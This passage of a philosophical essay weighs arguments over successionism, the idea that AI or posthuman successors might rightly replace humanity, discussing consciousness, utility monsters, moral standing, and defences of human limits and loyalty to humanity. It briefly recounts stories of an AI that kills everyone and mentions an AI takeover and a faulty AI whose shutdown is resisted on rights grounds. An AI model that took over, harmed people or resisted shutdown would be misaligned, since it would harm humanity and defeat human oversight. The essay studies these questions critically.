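### Whether the successors would be conscious

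If AI minds had no experiences, their lives could hardly be better than ours. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) allow that a successor might be rational without being conscious. They regard human extinction as a grave loss and propose artificial successors only as a fallback if climate change or incurable viruses brought humanity close to dying out.

Erler doubts that unconscious successors would be worth having even then. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life in a state like sleepwalking, unaware of everything we did, even if we became superb pianists or acquired encyclopaedic knowledge. He also imagines a world where systems like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, keep advancing science and culture with no conscious observer. That world would contain great achievements in one sense, but he questions whether it would have much value.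 He thinks we would have a much stronger reason to create successors if they were conscious.

Successionists usually agree, and reply that AIs can be conscious. Shiller argues that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, the right arrangement of them should produce a creature that acts as we do. He thinks there would be considerable pressure to accept that it also has experiences. He admits that he cannot properly defend this assumption. Barnett relies on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. But functionalism supports only the claim that some possible AI would be conscious. Companies build AI to do useful work, and a system might do that work very well without the particular processes that consciousness requires.

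A successionist could treat replacing humans with AI as a reasonable gamble, even if the AI might not be conscious. Suppose an AI civilisation would contain 1,000 times as much well-being as a human one if its members were conscious, and none if they were not. With a 10% chance of consciousness, its expected well-being would still be 100 times that of the human civilisation.

But anyone who reasons this way should also accept Bostrom's point about delay. If a few centuries of research would raise the chance of consciousness from 10% to 11%, the gain would far outweigh the losses from waiting. Someone who counts the whole future impersonally can't give much weight to the cures that people alive today would miss. Barnett gives real weight to people who already exist, so he can give that loss more weight. He also doubts that people would use the extra time well, and he fears the surveillance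 and coercion that a pause might require. Those are serious worries about policy, but rebutting the case for waiting would require showing that centuries of study were unlikely to improve the odds at all.

### Whether the successors would care about anything good

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose successionism despite holding similar views. They care about minds of every kind, including artificial ones that share none of our tastes, and they think humanity should build superintelligence someday. Soares has written that he would count a future full of strange minds having strange fun as a win. But they deny that the AI we are likely to build if we hurry would create such a future.

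Soares makes the point with a story about humans who meet the drones of an alien Ant Queen. The drones politely explain that they want to kill the humans and use their resources. The puzzled humans ask whether sentient life naturally respects other sentient life, and the drones answer that this is just something humans do. Wanting many kinds of creature to flourish is a broad and generous value, but not every mind has it. An AI could understand it perfectly without sharing it, so its builders would have to find a way to make the AI care.

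In another of his stories, an engineer takes comfort in the thought that an AI's goals would at least be complex. The AI later kills everyone and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows. No two shows are alike, but no one watches them, because neither the AI nor the puppets have feelings.

Barnett objects that critics of AI takeover judge the outcome by "human values", which assumes what they need to prove. He suggests substituting "North American values" to see how arbitrary the standard is. His objection is fair against someone who dislikes an AI civilisation merely because its art or customs are alien. It does not apply to the puppet shows, which a utilitarian with no preference for humans would also consider worthless.

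Faggella and Shiller have a better answer. Faggella requires the successor to be worthy, and Shiller assumes that we can choose our creations' psychology, so neither defends handing the world to whatever AI comes first. On their terms, what Soares describes is a failed succession. With this answer, the two sides agree on what would be good, but it removes any reason to hurry and makes the case for succession depend on AI developers making a worthy successor, which they may not be able to do.

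Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most possible minds would not value a diverse future, and that a single powerful AI that did not value one could prevent anyone else from creating it. But developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing rather than picking minds at random. This training might pass on some human concern for others, or it might only teach a system to describe that concern. Barnett points out that nobody has shown that AIs will care less about overall well-being than humans, who have a long record of cruelty. Nobody has shown that AIs will care as much, either, and a mistake could be permanent.

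### The utility monster

Even conscious and kind successors would not persuade everyone. *Why I am not a successionist* supports building a worthy successor if human extinction is nearly inevitable, but rejects choosing one because it would be "better". The philosopher Bernard Williams went further and defended partiality to humans as such. Robert Nozick's objection does not depend on special loyalty to our species. In 1974 he imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much more well-being from resources than anyone else that maximising the total would mean giving it everything and letting humanity perish. He thought any theory with this result must be wrong.

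Digital minds could be real examples of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gains far more well-being from resources than others would. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom described AI "super-beneficiaries" that might be cheap to run and live through hundreds of subjective years in a short time.

Shiller has a partial reply. Nozick's monster consumes people who are already alive, while in a gradual replacement nobody dies early and the humans who lose out never exist. This difference matters as long as people agree to let their numbers fall. If some of them refused and kept having children, taking their land for the AIs would increase total welfare. Shiller would reject doing so because he opposes coercion, but he could not justify that by total welfare alone.

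Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten AIs, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing the human with those AIs would raise both total and average well-being. If every such swap makes the world better, and "better than" is transitive, the best world has no humans. The philosopher Frank Hong has tried to argue against replacement by appealing only to well-being.

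Giving extra weight to the worst off doesn't defeat the case for replacing humans with AIs. A prioritarian might count the square root of each individual's well-being, so that further gains to happy beings matter less. An AI with a hundred times the well-being of the human it replaced would then count ten times as much, and ten such AIs would count a hundred times as much. A person-affecting theorist could say that a world is better only if it is better for someone. This blocks the replacement argument, since the new AIs would not otherwise have existed, but it also implies that ruining the environment makes the future no worse if it changes who is born.

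Hong's own proposal is group prioritarianism, which applies the diminishing weight to whole groups. The value of a world containing humans and AIs is

O = g(w<sub>h</sub>) + g(w<sub>s</sub>),

where w<sub>h</sub> is the humans' total well-being, w<sub>s</sub> is the AIs' total, and g is a function that rises more slowly as well-being increases. Once the AIs as a group have a great deal, a further unit of resources does more good if it goes to humans. The idea also fits some ordinary judgements. Many people think it would be worse to wipe out the polar bears for a shopping mall than to go without the mall, even if shoppers would gain more well-being than the bears would lose.

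How much protection humans get depends on g. Hong supposes that AIs are 1,000 times as efficient at turning resources into well-being and that g is the square root. The best division then gives humans about 0.1% of all resources. If the AIs are 10,000 times as efficient, the human share falls to about 0.01%. A thousandth of Bostrom's supercluster would be ample, at ten billion stars, but the same share of what supports eight billion people on Earth today would support only eight million.

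Under the square-root version, human extinction would also lose surprisingly little value. With 100 units of resources, Hong's best division has a value of about 316.4, while giving everything to the AIs has a value of about 316.2, which is only 0.05% less. If keeping humans wasted more than 0.1% of all resources, for instance through duplicated infrastructure, getting rid of them would be better under the theory.

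Other choices of g protect humanity much better. If g is the natural logarithm, the best division is half each, however efficient the AIs are. But a logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero, so the end of any existing group would be infinitely bad. This implies that no benefit to anyone could justify losing the polar bears, which few people believe. Some function between the two might give acceptable answers, but it is hard to see any other reason to choose it.

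Hong's theory depends just as heavily on how we sort beings into groups. If humans and AIs form a single group of persons, replacement is an improvement again. If each individual is a group, the theory reduces to ordinary prioritarianism. Hong suggests looking for features that explain large gaps in well-being, and being human or AI would be one. But he also says that deciding which groups matter requires judgements about which distributions are better, so a successionist who judges that replacement would be an improvement could group beings differently. Hong treats it as settled that sacrificing humanity to the monster is wrong. He therefore shows that someone who cares only about well-being can consistently defend humanity, but not that a successionist must.

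Hong treats the decision to create the AIs as a separate question. In his view, we cannot rank worlds that contain different groups, so bringing a new group into existence never makes the world better. This removes the duty to build super-beneficiaries, though it gives no reason against building them. It also has the odd result, which he acknowledges, that creating a new group by oppressing some existing people would not make the world worse.

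### Whether AIs could matter more than humans

Successionists can argue that AIs would have better lives than humans without claiming that an AI matters more than a person. Moral standing is how much a being's interests deserve consideration for its own sake, and most philosophers think that humans have the highest possible standing. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) describes three ways in which an AI's standing might exceed a human's.

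One way an AI might matter more than humans is by having much more of something that already gives humans their moral standing. On a classical utilitarian view, this is the capacity for pleasure and pain, so an AI capable of vastly more happiness might deserve much greater weight. On views inspired by Kant, it is rationality, and an AI might reason about its duties far better than we do. Other philosophers emphasise friendship, creative play and imaginative thought, and an AI might surpass us in these too.

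But we do not apply these theories to one another that way. People who feel intense joy and misery do not have more rights than calm people, and a brilliant logician does not matter more than her less logical brother. Schwitzgebel suggests there is plausibly a threshold above which everyone has full and equal standing. An AI far above that threshold would then be our equal. To rank higher, it might need so much more of the relevant capacity that it differed from us in kind.

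Some AI might also have higher moral standing than humans because it has a capacity that we cannot imagine. We tend to think that our ability to consider ethical norms raises our standing above that of sea turtles, which can feel pain but lack this ability. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters can dismiss the possibility that a further capacity would raise an AI's standing above ours. But pluralists, who base moral standing on several features, have no clear reason to think that humans possess all of them.

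Equal standing would protect humanity less than it seems to. If a billion people share a world with a trillion AIs, and every person and AI has an equal claim, the AIs have a thousand times as many claims. Schwitzgebel adds that a being with equal formal standing may still deserve more weight in practice if it has more at stake, just as utilitarians favour humans over mice. A threshold for equal standing therefore counters the successionist claim that each AI is worth more than a person, but not arguments based on the number of AIs or the richness of their lives.

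Schwitzgebel's last possibility is also a problem for successionists. An AI might split into a hundred copies and later merge again, and there may be no correct answer to whether it counts as one person, a hundred or something in between. If every copy had a full claim to resources, an AI could win any dispute over them by copying itself beforehand. If the copies counted as one, a galaxy full of them might contain very few individuals. Without a rule for counting, nobody could say how many lives Bostrom's 10<sup>38</sup> minds amount to, or how many AIs would replace one human being.

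## The case that some human goods depend on human limits

Successionists expect a more capable mind to have at least as much love, insight and joy as a human one. But some philosophers argue that courage, certain kinds of love and the satisfaction of a difficult skill exist only for beings who can fail, grow old or die. If they are right, a large enough gain in capacity would destroy these goods, even if everything else went well.

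### Odysseus and Calypso

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's essay "Transcending Humanity" (in *Love's Knowledge*, 1990) opens with a scene from Homer's *Odyssey*. The goddess Calypso has kept the shipwrecked Odysseus on her island for years and wants him as her husband. Burton, in *Odysseus, Calypso, and the Philosophy of Immortality*, describes her offer as eternal life with eternal youth. Odysseus admits that his wife Penelope is less beautiful than Calypso and will age and die, but he wants to go home to her.

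Nussbaum thinks readers want Odysseus to leave Calypso, partly because Homer's gods cannot have many of the things we admire in people. A god who can be anywhere at will has no use for a footrace. Gods who cannot be hurt or killed have little occasion for courage, and gods who lack nothing do not need each other's generosity. Odysseus and Penelope have a son to protect and a limited time together. With Calypso he would have endless pleasure, but nothing they did for each other could matter in the same way. First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life* traces a similar idea in Nussbaum's work on Greek ethics. Plato wanted the best things in life to be invulnerable, but Aristotle, as she reads him, thinks that exposure to risk and change makes a human life better.

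She objects to wanting no limits at all, but she does not conclude that people should put up with hunger and disease. An athlete can try to run faster without wishing for a body that makes running pointless, and people can become more perceptive and more loving within a human life.

Homer's story, however, leaves unclear whether Odysseus turns down immortality because he values a mortal life or only because the offer does not include Penelope. The note in Dickinson College Commentaries contrasts him with Menelaus, who will live for ever in a blissful place because his wife, Helen, is a daughter of Zeus. Menelaus does not have to choose between immortality and his wife. If Calypso had offered to make Penelope immortal too and Odysseus had still refused, he would be a much better example for Nussbaum.

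A good can also depend on some limit without depending on the limits humans have now. People who ran as fast as cheetahs could still race one another. A woman who expected to live another thousand years could still drown, so she would need courage to jump into a river after a child, perhaps more than we do. Blackford (2004) argues in *We Can Flourish as More than Human* that however much we enhance ourselves, we will remain somewhere between the animals and the gods, and will need projects that challenge our new abilities. Bostrom replies that a posthuman could be vulnerable, dependent and limited. Nussbaum's argument is strong against Calypso's offer but gives little reason to refuse a cure for ageing. It gives more reason not to become a mind stored in so many copies that almost nothing could kill it.

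Her later work lists basic human capabilities, including the ability to live a complete human life, to have good health, to play, and to love people and grieve for them. The paper *human nature and the transhuman* (2023) proposes using her approach to decide how far technology should transform humanity, in preference to the bioethicist Leon Kass's "wisdom of repugnance", which can too easily excuse irrational bias. Blackford draws on the same list and welcomes enhancement. Both uses are possible because most items on the list, such as health and thought, set a minimum without implying a maximum. But the list does rule out some changes that might make people happier, such as a treatment that ended grief, because it would take away one of the capabilities.

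### Agar's argument in *Humanity's End*

Nicholas Agar tries to show that the limits worth keeping are roughly the human ones. According to *Book review* (Bronstein, 2010), he seemed to accept in *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) that enhanced people would find meaning in harder projects and more complex art. But in *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that radical enhancement threatens human culture, relationships and even morality.

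The book's main idea is species-relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs the reasoning from Agar's opening chapters. With his appeal to precaution written in as a premise, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans should judge their options by human values.
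2. What members of one species properly value may lack value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement is likely to turn people into beings who are not human.
4. So radically enhanced people may live in ways that lack much of what humans value.
5. We should not risk so serious a loss unless those who favour the change can show how to avoid it.
6. So we should reject radical enhancement, at least until they have shown this.

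The first premise comes from the blog, as Agar does not state it. The second and third steps do not give the fourth enough support. Two species can differ in some values and share others, and Agar accepts that both may experience pain, for example. He therefore needs reasons to think that posthumans would lose the particular things we care about. Bostrom expects them to keep enjoying many human pleasures. Bronstein sides with Agar, observing that our ape relatives enjoy picking lice out of each other's hair but few humans do. But we have kept much of what grooming does for apes, including touch and company, so her example might equally suggest that social pleasures can survive a large gain in intelligence.

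The fifth premise is also open to dispute. Philosophical Disquisitions borrows the philosopher Neil Manson's analysis, on which any precautionary principle has to specify the harm that matters, how strong the evidence for it must be, and what we should do in response. Agar leaves all three too vague. If a mere possibility of disaster is enough to stop a policy, it can also count against his own policy, because a ban on radical life extension might deprive people of centuries of good life.

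Blackford reports that Agar concedes that people desire longer lives and stronger minds. Agar fears that radical enhancement would promote these human values at the expense of others. Since his concession means that human goods would be both gained and lost, he has to show that the losses would outweigh the gains.

### Why Agar accepts moderate enhancement

In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar explains further why a capacity might be worth increasing only up to a point. He contrasts two ways of measuring an improvement. On the "objective ideal", an enhancement is better the more it increases a capacity, whereas on the "anthropocentric ideal" we judge the result by human standards, and its value may fall as the capacity increases.

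Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, describes two of Agar's reasons for restraint in enhancement, one from sport and one from science. Agar holds that people value athletic feats within human limits because they can engage with them accurately, which they could not do with a superhuman's feats. In science, radically enhanced researchers might produce more accurate theories that nobody else could understand. Unenhanced scientists would have to accept these theories on authority and would lose much of what drew them to science. Because this loss falls on people other than those who enhance themselves, it harms society as well as being a reason for personal restraint.

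Agar's worry about loved ones starts from memory. He thinks that after a radical change, a person would find their earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, and so would forget them more easily. The change would in effect kill off the earlier self. A marriage or an old friendship depends heavily on a shared past, so it would be hard to sustain with somebody who no longer cared about that past. One spouse might vividly remember a honeymoon or a funeral that now meant almost nothing to the other.

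Agar also predicts that people who did not age would become extremely afraid of death, because they would lose so much in a fatal accident. Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for life extension, predicts the same and admits that he is afraid of driving. Blackford suspects that this fear is just a quirk of de Grey's. If Agar were right, people with centuries ahead of them might stop travelling to see each other, but there is no good evidence that they would.

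The nearest real cases are patients who receive deep brain stimulation for conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some acquire new dispositions, feel unlike themselves and wonder whether a trait belongs to them or to the device. Family and friends sometimes notice the change too. Brennan replies that these patients only wanted relief from their symptoms, whereas people seeking enhancement would want their minds to change and could prepare for it. That is a fair point about the patients, but an enhanced person's family may still be unprepared for the change. The cases show that brain technology can unsettle someone's sense of who they are, but they provide little evidence about whether greater intelligence would make people stop loving their families.

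### Being human and staying human

Critics accuse Agar of arguing in a circle. He judges posthuman lives by human values because we are human, but being human does not by itself require anyone to stay human. Agar can avoid the circle by appealing directly to what people care about. Odysseus goes home because he wants a certain life with Penelope, which he can have only if he remains human. Anyone who wants such a life has a reason to avoid changes that would end it, whether or not they care about humanity as such.

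The criticism does succeed against someone who treats species membership itself as the reason. Philosophical Disquisitions raises a related difficulty. If posthuman life lacks value only from a human point of view, why not adopt one from which it is valuable? Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures. His answer requires the human species to have a reasonably clear boundary.

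Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another but not with outsiders, and he expects radical enhancement to create barriers to reproduction. Blackford thinks any such barriers would be mostly psychological, and perhaps no higher than existing ones between social classes. People who did not age might marry mainly among themselves, as rich people in Hollywood do, and still belong to the same breeding population as everyone else. Bronstein adds that Agar's definition may become obsolete if most reproduction takes place in a laboratory dish. She suggests defining a species as a group engaged in "social reproduction". On that definition, humans and posthumans would be separate species if they no longer passed on a common way of life, but Agar and his critics disagree about whether they would still share one.

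Agar's more personal worries do not depend on whether enhanced people belong to a different species. A man of 600 might have children with an unenhanced woman and still have lost interest in his old friends, while members of a new species might be devoted to their human grandparents. Blackford concludes that species-relativism contributes little to Agar's case. He also doubts that humans share a rich enough set of values to settle the matter, since people differ greatly in how much they value understanding, excitement or physical skill. He advises Agar to appeal instead to the values he happens to share with his readers. The argument would then be more modest, and a reader who cared much more about physics than about old friendships could consistently reject it.

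### Clovers, farmers and sleep

Bostrom answers a more general version of Agar's view in his essay on posthumans. On this version, perhaps a human life can go well or badly only within a human "way of life", a whole pattern of relationships, roles, habits and beliefs. It would not be good for a clover to grow into a rhododendron, or for a fly to start living like a raven. A thriving clover is doing as well as a thriving rhododendron. Similarly, it might be good for posthumans to be posthuman and yet not good for any human to become one.

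Bostrom thinks some of this objection's appeal comes from a worry about identity, because the clover would presumably stop existing. He answers the rest by distinguishing people from plants. A clover "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas a person's interests depend partly on what she is interested in, or would be under certain conditions. So he thinks it makes sense to say that a new way of living would be good for her.

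A person also has more than one function. A farmer may be a singer, a mother and a driver as well, and may later become a shopkeeper. She ought to look after her crops while she farms, but that does not mean she ought to remain a farmer. Likewise, humans have good reason to sleep, but a posthuman who did not need sleep would not, and our current need for sleep is no reason to keep that need.

This is convincing for jobs and bodily needs, and less so for love. A father does not think of his concern for his daughter as he thinks of his need for sleep. He would have good reason to refuse a drug that removed the concern, even if it also removed any distress at losing it. Bostrom recognises that some interests may be unconditional in this way, giving us reason not to become beings who lack them. He grants that individuals can have such interests, as Mr Bloggs did in his marriage, but denies that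 human nature gives them to everyone.

Bostrom considers two accounts of what human beings are for. If our purpose were to spread our genes, the best plan for a modern man might be to donate as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics, and he knows of no moral philosopher who thinks that is a good life. If our purpose is to develop our reason, posthumans could do it better. He adds that so much in human nature is bad that we have no reason to think a trait good because it is natural.

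Those replies defeat the claim that human nature forbids enhancement. They do not address the case of a woman who wants to grow old and slow down with her husband, and who would not see life together in ageless bodies as the same thing. Bostrom would count her as an exception, but he has no evidence about how many people feel the same way.

### Chafing at the merely human

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks we should embrace our mortality. In an exchange published in 2013, which Blackford discusses, Niko Kolodny replies that Scheffler may have shown only that an endless life would not be a human life, or one with human values in it. We might still prefer such a life, and Kolodny asks why we should not "chafe at being confined to the merely human".

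We would have no reason to prefer an endless life that contained nothing we now value, and Kolodny appears to concede that we could not choose such a life on the basis of our present values. Blackford thinks Kolodny concedes too much, because many people already want much longer and healthier lives, and evolution may have produced a species whose nature is to try to change itself. Blackford also argues that ageing serves no purpose we need to respect. Natural selection acts only weakly on bodies that have finished reproducing, so our decline is a side effect of evolution.

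People could live far longer than 80 years and still be mortal. Someone who lived for a thousand years would still die, would still have to choose some projects over others, and could still lose people. But their time would be less scarce. Two friends with centuries left could put off a visit for ten years while losing little, so they might see each other less often.

Bernard Williams argued that an immortal life would end in unbearable boredom. Nussbaum, despite her sympathy for human limits, has suggested that this view may reflect Williams's temperament more than the nature of immortality. Richard Momeyer points out that the world is too varied for us to run out of new experiences, and that repetition need not be boring, since appetites for food and sex return. Even Agar doubts that boredom is inevitable. Interest in living therefore seems to be one of the human goods less likely to depend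 on a short life.

### Choosing by values that will change

Agar's later book relies heavily on the idea of a transformative change, which alters a person's mind or body so much that they have good reason to evaluate their experiences and achievements quite differently. The philosopher L. A. Paul gives the standard account in *Transformative Experience* (2014). A transformative experience, such as becoming a parent, teaches you something you could learn only by going through it and changes the standards by which you judge it. Your preferences are different afterwards, and Paul asks whether you should use the earlier or the later ones to decide whether to have the experience.

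Suppose a man chooses to become radically more intelligent, drifts away from his wife and brothers, and says a century later that he has never been happier. Agar would not accept this as proof that the man chose well. The choice may have been a terrible mistake by the values he had when he made it, and the change removed his ability to regret it. Agar therefore thinks people should make such choices by the values they have now.

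Blackford makes a similar point with Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Most of Huxley's characters are content and would not want to live in our society, but their rulers have removed love, friendship and serious art. Nussbaum also distrusts contentment as a measure of wellbeing, because people who live in severe deprivation often stop wanting anything better. Her point also applies to us, since we may have come to accept ageing because nobody has yet been able to avoid it. In that case, our present values are not an entirely reliable guide either.

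In his 2021 paper, Blackford agrees with Agar that we have to choose by our present values. He does not believe that any values have authority over us independently of what we care about, and we cannot yet know what our future values will be. But he thinks our present values are partly open to change. People who train as doctors or join the army expect their priorities to change, and some want them to. If people valued keeping all their current values, every transformative choice would be a mistake, and hardly anyone thinks so. The values of societies are also partly open to change. Blackford suggests that our ancestors might have prevented the loss of many sexual taboos if they had foreseen it, and many of us are glad they did not.

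Radical enhancement differs from these cases because nobody has been through it. A medical student can watch doctors and ask how the job has changed them. Blackford borrows Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration, in which you try to acquire the values of a role you can partly see, and adventure, as when a young American travels around Europe to "find herself". For now, radical enhancement can only be an adventure, and a very risky one. He concludes that any route to it should go through moderate enhancement, with pauses to assess the results and decide whether to continue. He also insists that no step should weaken people's existing empathy and social bonds.

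Blackford's argument supports Agar's limit only for the time being. Agar wants a permanent limit near the top of the present human range. Blackford gives us reason to stop near that point while nobody knows what lies beyond it. Once many people have lived well to 130, that reason no longer counts against living to 130, though it may still count against living to 300. To defend a permanent limit, Agar would have to show that particular goods disappear above it, though Blackford has not shown that they survive.

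Brennan tries to answer Agar fully by making enhancement gradual. Each generation would accept only moderate enhancements, these would become normal, and the next generation would add some more. No enhancement could change a person more than moderately from their own baseline, measured at the age of two or later. Some enhancements would therefore have to come before birth or in early childhood, so that nobody went through a radical change as an adult. Brennan admits that most transhumanists alive today would gain little from this.

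The plan would protect friendships between people of the same age quite well, since they would start from similar levels. It fits less well with Bostrom's condition that a person freely choose each step, although children do not choose their schooling either. It also allows values to drift so far that after twenty generations, each content with what the previous one had done, nobody might understand why Odysseus went home. Pausing to take stock would reveal that loss only if the people doing it still cared about what their ancestors had valued.

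## The case for loyalty to humanity and to what already exists

Nussbaum and Agar defend human limits by pointing to goods that more capable beings would lack. Someone who doubts that such goods exist, and who thinks posthumans or AI systems might live better than we do, could still want humanity to continue. One reason, offered by the philosopher Bernard Williams, is loyalty to our own kind. Another, offered by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, is the value of things that already exist.

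### Williams and the benevolent visitors

In "The Human Prejudice", Williams argued that we can favour human beings without thinking that they matter to the universe. He writes in his own summary, in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, that the philosophers who call this outlook a prejudice are the ones trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

Grau (2016) argues in *A Sensible Speciesism?* that the universe has no point of view, so human beings are neither important nor unimportant to it, but they are important to one another. Ethics comes from human beings, and unsurprisingly much of it is about them. When we hear that people are inside a burning building, we send all the help we can without first asking how intelligent they are.

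Peter Singer and others would replace the category "human" with properties that other beings might share, such as sentience, rationality or moral agency. Williams calls this view personism and asks why those properties matter. If they matter because we care about them, then humanity can matter for the same reason, since we care about it too. If they matter because the universe is simply better with rational beings in it, personists are relying on the cosmic standard they claim to do without. Williams could put the same question to a successionist who relies on impersonal value.

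The lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* argue that Williams has not shown that humanists are right, only that personists have no higher authority. Someone who says that humans do not matter more than other animals is also speaking from a human point of view. All our judgements may start from that point of view without putting humans first, just as a Norwegian can judge a ski race without favouring Norway.

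Williams also attacks the idea of an impartial observer who cares equally about everyone. He says an observer who took on all the world's suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who favours enhancement, reply that Williams has left out happiness. Grau answers that the pleasures would be little consolation to any sane being who felt all that pain. Grau may be right, but feeling everyone's pain would probably make the observer a worse judge, so its distress is poor evidence about whether those lives are worth living.

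Williams then turns to science fiction, imagining aliens who are disgusting to look at but cleverer and morally better than we are. They are benevolent and well informed, and they conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices. In one version, they offer to remove the prejudices painlessly, along with some of our cultural peculiarities. In another, they decide to remove us. Some humans might side with them. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) reports that Williams thinks the only question left is "Which side are you on?"

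Speaking of Research expects that truly moral aliens would recognise us as fellow moral agents and leave us alone. But Williams's aliens want to change us because they have already examined how we behave as moral agents.

Singer says he would side with whoever was doing what was right, even if this meant accepting the end of our species to prevent much greater injustice and misery. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge would ever find this necessary. Savulescu allows people to resist out of self-interest, though he also says we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest doesn't address Williams's question, which was whether resistance could be morally justified. Self-interest also wouldn't explain why a childless man of 90 might fight for people who will outlive him.

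Part of the example's appeal may come from our sympathy for self-government, which has little to do with species. Williams compares the human resistance to a people defending their culture against a group that wants to dominate or assimilate them. We often sympathise with such people, even though both groups are human, because they want to govern themselves. Someone could fight the aliens for that reason and not object to the same changes if humanity freely chose them. Williams's argument is therefore more persuasive against an AI takeover than against the gradual, voluntary replacement that Shiller proposes.

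### The comparison with racism

A racist could also say that ethics starts from our point of view and that white people matter more to us. Williams thinks racism and favouring humans have worked differently in practice. Racists have usually either discriminated without giving a reason or made false claims, for instance about intelligence, to excuse it. People openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason and seldom feel they need another.

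Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, since a racist could drop the false claims and say that he just prefers his own race. Grau points out that Williams was describing how these attitudes have actually worked, and that Williams admits the difference does not prove humanism innocent. Grau seems to read Williams correctly, but this does not answer Savulescu's objection. A racist who offered no false excuses would still be doing something wrong, and we need to know why a humanist is not.

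Another difference, according to Williams, is that oppressed groups eventually speak for themselves while animals never will, so we can only ask how we should treat animals. This reply is much weaker when the outsider is an AI, which might argue for its own interests more fluently than most people can. Its arguments might only imitate the human writing it learned from. But if it had interests and could explain them, it would resemble an excluded human group more closely than animals do.

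Savulescu also considers species membership arbitrary because it depends on chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon rather than carbon, and expects we would hardly mind. Grau agrees that we would hardly mind, but argues that we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human, because our everyday idea of a human being is older than biology and covers those who share our kind of life. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

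Grau's answer makes the boundary less arbitrary but easier to cross. If silicon neighbours count as human because they live as we do, an AI that had spent forty years as somebody's friend and colleague might have a claim to count too. Loyalty to humanity would then exclude only those AIs whose lives differed enough from ours.

In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) look for a defence of partiality for humanity that does not depend on Williams. They explore the view that partiality is justified only when the attachment behind it is valuable. For example, you may save your drowning brother instead of two strangers, but you may not save one stranger instead of two because he shares your race. Anyone defending partiality for humanity on this view has to say what is valuable about the relation between two humans who will never meet.

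Shared vulnerability, dependence on one another and a common history are plausible grounds for partiality towards humanity. They would explain fairly well how this partiality differs from racism, since people of different races share all three. But they come in degrees, and an AI might acquire some of them. Pugh and colleagues conclude that even a defensible partiality for humanity could at most set limits on enhancement.

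This partiality is also compatible with serious duties to outsiders. Williams thought we should extend our sympathies to other animals, and Grau leaves open how much extra weight humans should get. Someone could be loyal to humanity in this sense by giving a human's pain slightly more weight than an AI's or by giving an AI's pain no weight at all, but the comparison with racism is much more damaging to the second position.

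### Recent defences of preferring humans to AI

The forum post *It's OK to be biased towards humans* begins with artists whose work AI image generators might replace. Many of them argue that AI does not really learn or create. The author thinks they should not rely on this argument, because future systems may do both. People can grant that an AI has some human-like abilities and still decline to treat it as human. The author happily calls this a bias and says it needs no further justification.

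But the same author would welcome a race of peaceful, artful, friendly aliens. The author values a set of "people-y qualities" that humans have, some animals share, and nobody has managed to define. A gentle and artistic AI might have them too. The author also accepts that future humans might one day trust an AI enough to give it responsibility for their future. So the author makes a good case against obeying a machine just because it is clever, but does not say that humans must always come first.

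In *How to Prevent the Coming Inhuman Future*, the writer and neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that being human has moral value beyond happiness. He describes the plaster bodies at Pompeii, where mothers sheltered their children as they died, and says that their humanity makes their deaths so moving. He proposes a "Shakespeare Test", under which a future is still human if its inhabitants would still appreciate Shakespeare and his plays would still reflect something in their lives.

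Hoel admits that what counts as human is very subjective. He also says that our ethics cannot judge civilisations very different from ours, which contradicts his claim that several of them are horrors. His test may still be useful, because a society in which nobody understood Lear's grief for Cordelia would probably have lost much that we care about. But posthumans who kept their taste for human culture, as Bostrom expects, might pass it easily.

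In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) propose putting human interests first when they genuinely conflict with those of AI. They also argue that we should presume AI systems are not conscious until there is evidence to the contrary. They worry about cases such as an emergency at a power station, where operators might hesitate to switch off a faulty AI because campaigners had called the shutdown a violation of its rights.

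Zhou and colleagues expect people to revise these default positions as they learn more about consciousness. The presumption is easiest to defend while we know very little. If we had good evidence that an AI was in agony, uncertainty would no longer help to justify ignoring it. Zhou and colleagues also observe that only humans decide the status of AI. That is true for now, but having the power to decide does not entitle us to decide in our own favour. Parents, for example, decide almost everything for a baby, but they have to consider the baby's interests.

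Others defend humanity against people who despise it. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), the philosopher Shannon Vallor says that contempt for human beings grows out of loneliness, exhaustion and failing institutions, and that people mistake it for enlightenment. Williams warned that hopes of improving humanity can come dangerously close to self-hatred. Vallor and Williams may be right about some people, but others just want a better memory, and Pugh and colleagues see no reason why people who want to improve must hate what they are now.

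### Cohen on existing value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) argues for a bias towards keeping existing valuable things, which include much more than people. He bases this mainly on two ways of valuing a thing that go beyond the amount or type of value in it.

Particular valuing means valuing a thing as the particular valuable thing it is. Pugh and colleagues give the example of the Great Pyramid. Suppose builders could put up a more beautiful pyramid, but only by demolishing the existing one and using its site. Someone who cared only about the amount of beauty in the world would let them. Cohen thinks the existing pyramid gives us a reason to refuse, even if we have no special connection to it.

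In personal valuing, people value a thing because of its relation to them. A family might keep a shaky old dining table because a grandfather built it or because they had their best conversations around it, though a stranger could reasonably throw it out. Cohen briefly adds that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes.

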